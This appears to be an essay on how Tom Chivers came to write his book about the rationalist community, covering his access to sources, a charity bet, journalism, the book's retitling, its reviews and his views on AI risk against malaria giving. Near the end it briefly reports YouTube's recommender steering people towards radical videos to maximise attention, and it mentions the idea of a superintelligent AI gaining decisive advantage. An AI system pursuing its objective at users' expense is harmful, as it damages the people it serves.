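Hassabis (2026) gives DeepMind's grander view of the legacy in *From games to biology and beyond*, saying the win heralded the modern era of AI and still informs the company's work on artificial general intelligence. He has an interest in saying so, and "heralded" doesn't specify how much AlphaGo caused. AlphaGo did show publicly that large neural networks could acquire skills nobody knew how to program. Russell's more modest conclusion has held up best, because language models also owe much of their success to training neural networks on a far larger scale.

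Yudkowsky's January post has held up better than his post about the match. In January he suggested that the next warning sign might be a sudden jump in machines' ability to write programs. Machines did become very good at programming, but this took several years and came through language models. Chivers was right that AI was becoming more general, but Go was weak evidence for that and a poor guide to where generality would come from. As late as January 2022, ten months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, he told Greenberg that he thought DeepMind had come closest.

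## From the article to the book

Before the AlphaGo article, a literary agent who liked Chivers' writing had taken him to several lunches in central London and urged him to write a book, though neither of them knew what about. After the article, the agent suggested the rationalists, who sounded fascinating. Chivers told Clearer Thinking that the idea suited him because he had already "downloaded quite a lot of information about them" into his brain. In a shorter version he gave to the Anti-Apocalyptus newsletter, the lunch invitation came after the article, but the article is the turning point in both accounts.

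Chivers and the agent put together a proposal, and the publisher Weidenfeld & Nicolson won the book in a three-way auction. The Bookseller, a trade magazine, reported that the editor Paul Murphy had bought the British and Commonwealth rights from Will Francis of the agency Janklow & Nesbit, who was presumably the agent from the lunches. The working title was *The Rationalists: Artificial Intelligence and the Geeks Who Want to Save the World*. Murphy said that other books about AI tended to focus on the technology and its economic impact, while this one told the story of the people thinking about it. Chivers said the rationalists had "important things to say" about AI, thought, charity and what it means to be human, so he was sympathetic to his subject from the start.

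The Bookseller still described him as BuzzFeed's science correspondent, which suggests that he sold the book before he left the company. Chivers gave a matching account in March 2021, when he answered questions on the Effective Altruism Forum, a website about how to do the most good with money and time. He said BuzzFeed UK had made many cuts in late 2017 and offered staff voluntary redundancy. He accepted because he had a book to write and might have lost the job anyway. He went freelance in January 2018.

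For his research he flew to Berkeley, California, where the most committed rationalists lived in group houses. He stayed in "a grim Airbnb above a nightclub" and tried to get people to talk to him, and a few did. Chivers has not dated the trip in his interviews. One reader in LessWrong's *Discussion Thread* about the book noticed that much of it concerned events in 2017 and that its latest reference was to early 2018.

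### Getting access

Chivers found it "quite hard" to get into the community. Crowley, who had emailed him about the Telegraph review, looked after him at meetings. But Chivers told the newsletter that Alexander, who had a reputation as the nicest man in the world, was stand-offish with him, and that Yudkowsky was wary too. According to Aaronson, Yudkowsky apparently agreed to answer only technical questions, and only by Skype. This excluded most of what a profile writer would want to ask, but Chivers could still ask the questions most relevant to whether Yudkowsky was right about AI.

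Chivers did not blame them, and said that suspicion of journalists was probably a wise starting point. He never got what he called an "all-access pass" and described himself as on the fringe of the community.

The limits may have affected the book. One chapter says the rationalists had scattered and no longer had a central hub, but LessWrong's team had announced a relaunch of the site in June 2017. A member of the team wrote in the discussion thread that they were sad to see the relaunch left out, and wondered whether the people Chivers met had not told him about it. They conceded that the chapter was partly true, because the new LessWrong had not become as much of a hub as they wanted.

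### The bet

While he was doing his interviews, Chivers introduced himself on the Slate Star Codex subreddit, a discussion forum for the blog's readers. He used his real name instead of the pseudonym he used for posts about his Warhammer models, explained that he was writing a book about the community, and invited questions. Some users suggested meetups he could attend. One warned everyone to stay away, saying the book would be a hatchet job that made rationalists look weird.

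Alexander then joined the discussion and said that he had spoken to Chivers, who seemed a reasonable guy. He offered to bet $1,000, payable to charity, that the book would not be a hatchet job, with someone independent to decide. As Chivers remembers it, the other user conceded on the subreddit a couple of years later and said he would pay. Chivers believed the money had gone to the charity Alexander chose, but he did not know which one it was. He hoped it was a suitably rationalist one, such as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

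Chivers told this story from memory in 2022, and he thought it showed a lot about the rationalists. Many of them like to bet on their disagreements, because a bet makes people say exactly what they expect and gives them a reason to be honest. Alexander's offer was also generous to a journalist he had treated warily in person. But it covered only one way for the book to go wrong, since a book that was far too kind to the rationalists would have won him the bet just as easily.

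### Why rationalists distrusted journalists

Greenberg, the host of Clearer Thinking, had a "mini theory" about the fear of hatchet jobs. In his account, rationalists agree to talk to a journalist and try to explain their ideas. The journalist then writes about the community's strangest social customs and mentions the ideas only in passing.

Chivers partly accepted the criticism. His book covers polyamory, having more than one romantic partner with everyone's knowledge, because it is a real feature of the community and would have been hard to leave out. Greenberg pointed out that polyamory is much more common among rationalists than elsewhere, but still a minority practice. Chivers added that how common it is depends on who counts as a rationalist. People who live in Berkeley group houses and work for rationalist organisations are a small group at the centre, and most people who have read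 Slate Star Codex probably wouldn't call themselves rationalists.

His own explanation was that rationalists are bad at predicting which of their remarks will cause outrage. He borrowed an idea from the blogger John Nerst, who distinguishes between people who readily "decouple" a claim from its context and people who don't. If someone says that the Wehrmacht, Nazi Germany's army, was an efficient fighting force that other organisations could learn from, a strong decoupler hears a claim about organisation, while many other people hear praise for Nazis. Chivers thought that rationalists are mostly decouplers and journalists mostly are not, so they often misunderstand each other.

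A rationalist may say a hundred things that seem equally ordinary and then get a lot of abuse for one of them. Since the attacks look random, the safest policy is never to talk to journalists. Chivers sympathised with this, and told the newsletter that many rationalists see journalists as an extension of the people who react angrily to them online.

If Greenberg is right, a reporter who takes the ideas seriously can solve the problem, but if Chivers is right, talking to even a fair reporter is risky because an accurate quotation can still cause a backlash. Both explanations are plausible, and they don't conflict. Yudkowsky's insistence on technical questions would have given him some protection either way.

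Chivers gave a further reason for caution in his answers on the Effective Altruism Forum. He thought rationalists were too quick to assume that journalists are out to destroy people, but he admitted that when he writes about a charity that tells parents not to vaccinate their children, he fully intends to damage it. A wary rationalist therefore needs to know whether a particular reporter has decided that the community is harmful, which is hard to tell in advance. Chivers himself was reluctant to advise effective altruists about the press, because he had got the New York Times' dealings with Alexander "so badly wrong". Many rationalists had thought the newspaper was out to destroy Alexander, and it published an article about him in February 2021. Chivers knew both sides and still misjudged the case, so people outside journalism had good reason to be nervous.

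### Publication and a new title

Weidenfeld & Nicolson published the book as *The AI Does Not Hate You* in June 2019, on the 13th according to Goodreads. The paperback is titled *The Rationalist's Guide to the Galaxy*. Chivers explained that he had a new editor by then, who felt the book was more about the rationalist community than about AI. He trusted her judgment, but on "starkly honest" reflection he suspected that the hardback hadn't sold very well and that she hoped a new title would help. A few people thought he had written a second book.

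Crowley preferred the old title but admitted that it had misled "loads" of people into thinking the book was about how "AI is Good, Actually". The title does sound reassuring without the rest of Yudkowsky's sentence, about the other uses an AI could find for people's atoms.

Weidenfeld & Nicolson also changed its description of the book. It called the first edition a book about AI and AI risk, but "more importantly about a community". For *The Rationalist's Guide to the Galaxy*, it dropped AI risk from that sentence and started with the community. This was a return to the original plan, since the working title had put the rationalists first.

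### Sympathy and critical distance

Alexander deserved to win his bet. One rationalist in the LessWrong thread was impressed by how the book had turned out "given the suspicion many people had", and was glad that it avoided "lazy potshots against nerds". Aaronson called it a triumph. The least enthusiastic review, *Could AI enslave humanity before it destroys it entirely?* (Poole, 2019) in the Spectator, came from outside the community. Poole found the book "pleasantly journalistic if rather dishevelled" and preferred a new one by Stuart Russell, which he thought better reasoned and more orderly. He criticised Chivers's organisation and argument, but did not accuse him of unfairness.

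Whether Chivers was too kind to the rationalists is harder to settle. Aaronson predicted that critics would call him a "closet rationalist" who could not write about the group with any detachment. Aaronson replied that Chivers constantly challenged the rationalists he met, often with objections that, if valid, would have been fatal to their worldview. Wood (2019), in *Superintelligence, Rationality, and the Race to Save the World*, judged the book "friendly, fair-minded, and (occasionally) critical", but Wood shared the community's worry about AI. Topperfalkon, a reader on the book site StoryGraph, came closest to the complaint Aaronson expected, giving the book four stars but counting its "largely sympathetic take" on the rationalists as a drawback.

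The best evidence that Chivers' sympathy for the rationalists made the book less impartial is in two short chapters, one on feminism and one on neoreaction, a far-right movement whose followers had argued their case on rationalist websites. A rationalist in the LessWrong thread described both as giving "the sort of defense that Scott Alexander would give". This reader liked the chapters and had no reason to make them look biased.

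The feminism chapter covers the online quarrel that had drawn Aaronson closer to the community. In 2014 he wrote a comment on his blog about how terrified he had been of speaking to women when he was young, and some feminist bloggers attacked him for it. Chivers called the comment "thoughtful and rather sweet". Aaronson quotes the passage at length in his review, but because it is about him, he is not in a good position to judge whether Chivers was too soft.

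On AI, Chivers relied heavily on the judgment of the people who had helped him. He told the newsletter that when he disagreed with Crowley or with Anna Salamon, a co-founder of the Center for Applied Rationality, which teaches rationalist techniques, his first reaction was "well, then I'm probably wrong".

Bayesian Investor's *The AI Does Not Hate You* (2019), a review by a blogger in the rationalist community, praised how carefully Chivers had read and how he wrote only about things he understood. But the blogger thought he had given only vague hints about an important step in the argument, why other AIs could not stop a single bad one. Many rationalists expected the first AI past some threshold to gain a decisive advantage over all the others. This is one of the most disputed parts of their case, and a more sceptical writer would probably have pressed them on it.

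Still, Chivers did not fully adopt his sources' conclusions. He called himself "rationalist-adjacent", and he donated differently from those who put AI first.

### AI risk and malaria

After the book, Chivers told the Anti-Apocalyptus newsletter that it was debatable whether superintelligent AI was a serious problem, but he thought it was plausible. His everyday example was YouTube's recommendation system, whose goal was to maximise clicks or attention. He said it did this by steering people towards ever more radical videos, which neither society nor YouTube wanted. The first commenter under Aaronson's review concluded from the same example that the AI-risk story is an excellent metaphor for existing systems but will never literally come true. Neither the YouTube example nor the program that won at noughts and crosses can show how bad the problem could get.

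Chivers also accepted the logic that leads many effective altruists to prioritize work on AI risk. Bostrom had calculated that a vast number of people could live in the future if humanity survives. If so, even a slight reduction in the risk of extinction could matter more than anything else a person might do. Chivers said the argument was legitimate "if you follow the maths through", and he was glad some people were working on the problem.

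Chivers had a small monthly direct debit to GiveWell, an organisation that looks for charities that do the most good per pound, and was happy for the money to fund malaria prevention and deworming. In March 2021 he said that he ought to give more and promised to double the donation that day. He doubted that his donations would make any difference to large AI research institutes, whereas a given amount spent on malaria would save a life. He also advised against including MIRI among three charities recommended to newcomers, although he "really" liked it, because newcomers to effective altruism already had enough strange ideas to accept.

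Chivers explained his hesitation with a thought experiment called Pascal's mugging. A stranger asks for your wallet and promises to bring it back tomorrow with ten times as much money in it. You refuse, so he promises a billion times as much, then a trillion. If you think there is a one in a million chance that he is honest, handing over the wallet becomes a good bet on paper once he promises more than a million times what is in it. Almost everyone thinks it would still be foolish. Chivers sometimes wondered whether people who worked on AI risk were making the same mistake, by letting an enormous payoff outweigh a tiny chance of success.

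A reader who commented on the Anti-Apocalyptus newsletter interview objected that Chivers was misusing the term "Pascal's mugging", which concerns probabilities of less than about one in a trillion. Probabilities that small create a special problem for theories of decision-making. The reader thought Chivers was really worried about something else, perhaps "cause robustness", meaning how well the case for a cause survives if some of its assumptions are wrong.

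Some invented figures show why the reader was right. Suppose there is a 1% chance that AI will kill everyone, and that £10 billion of research would remove the danger. Then £100 buys a one in 10 billion chance of saving humanity, which is a hundred times too likely to count as a mugging by the reader's standard. With 8 billion people alive, that chance is worth 0.8 of a life on average, far more than £100 could achieve against malaria, even without counting future generations. But nobody knows whether any amount of research would remove the danger, whereas researchers can count the deaths that bed nets prevent. Chivers had good reason to prefer malaria charities because the evidence for them was better, not because the probability of saving humanity was too small.
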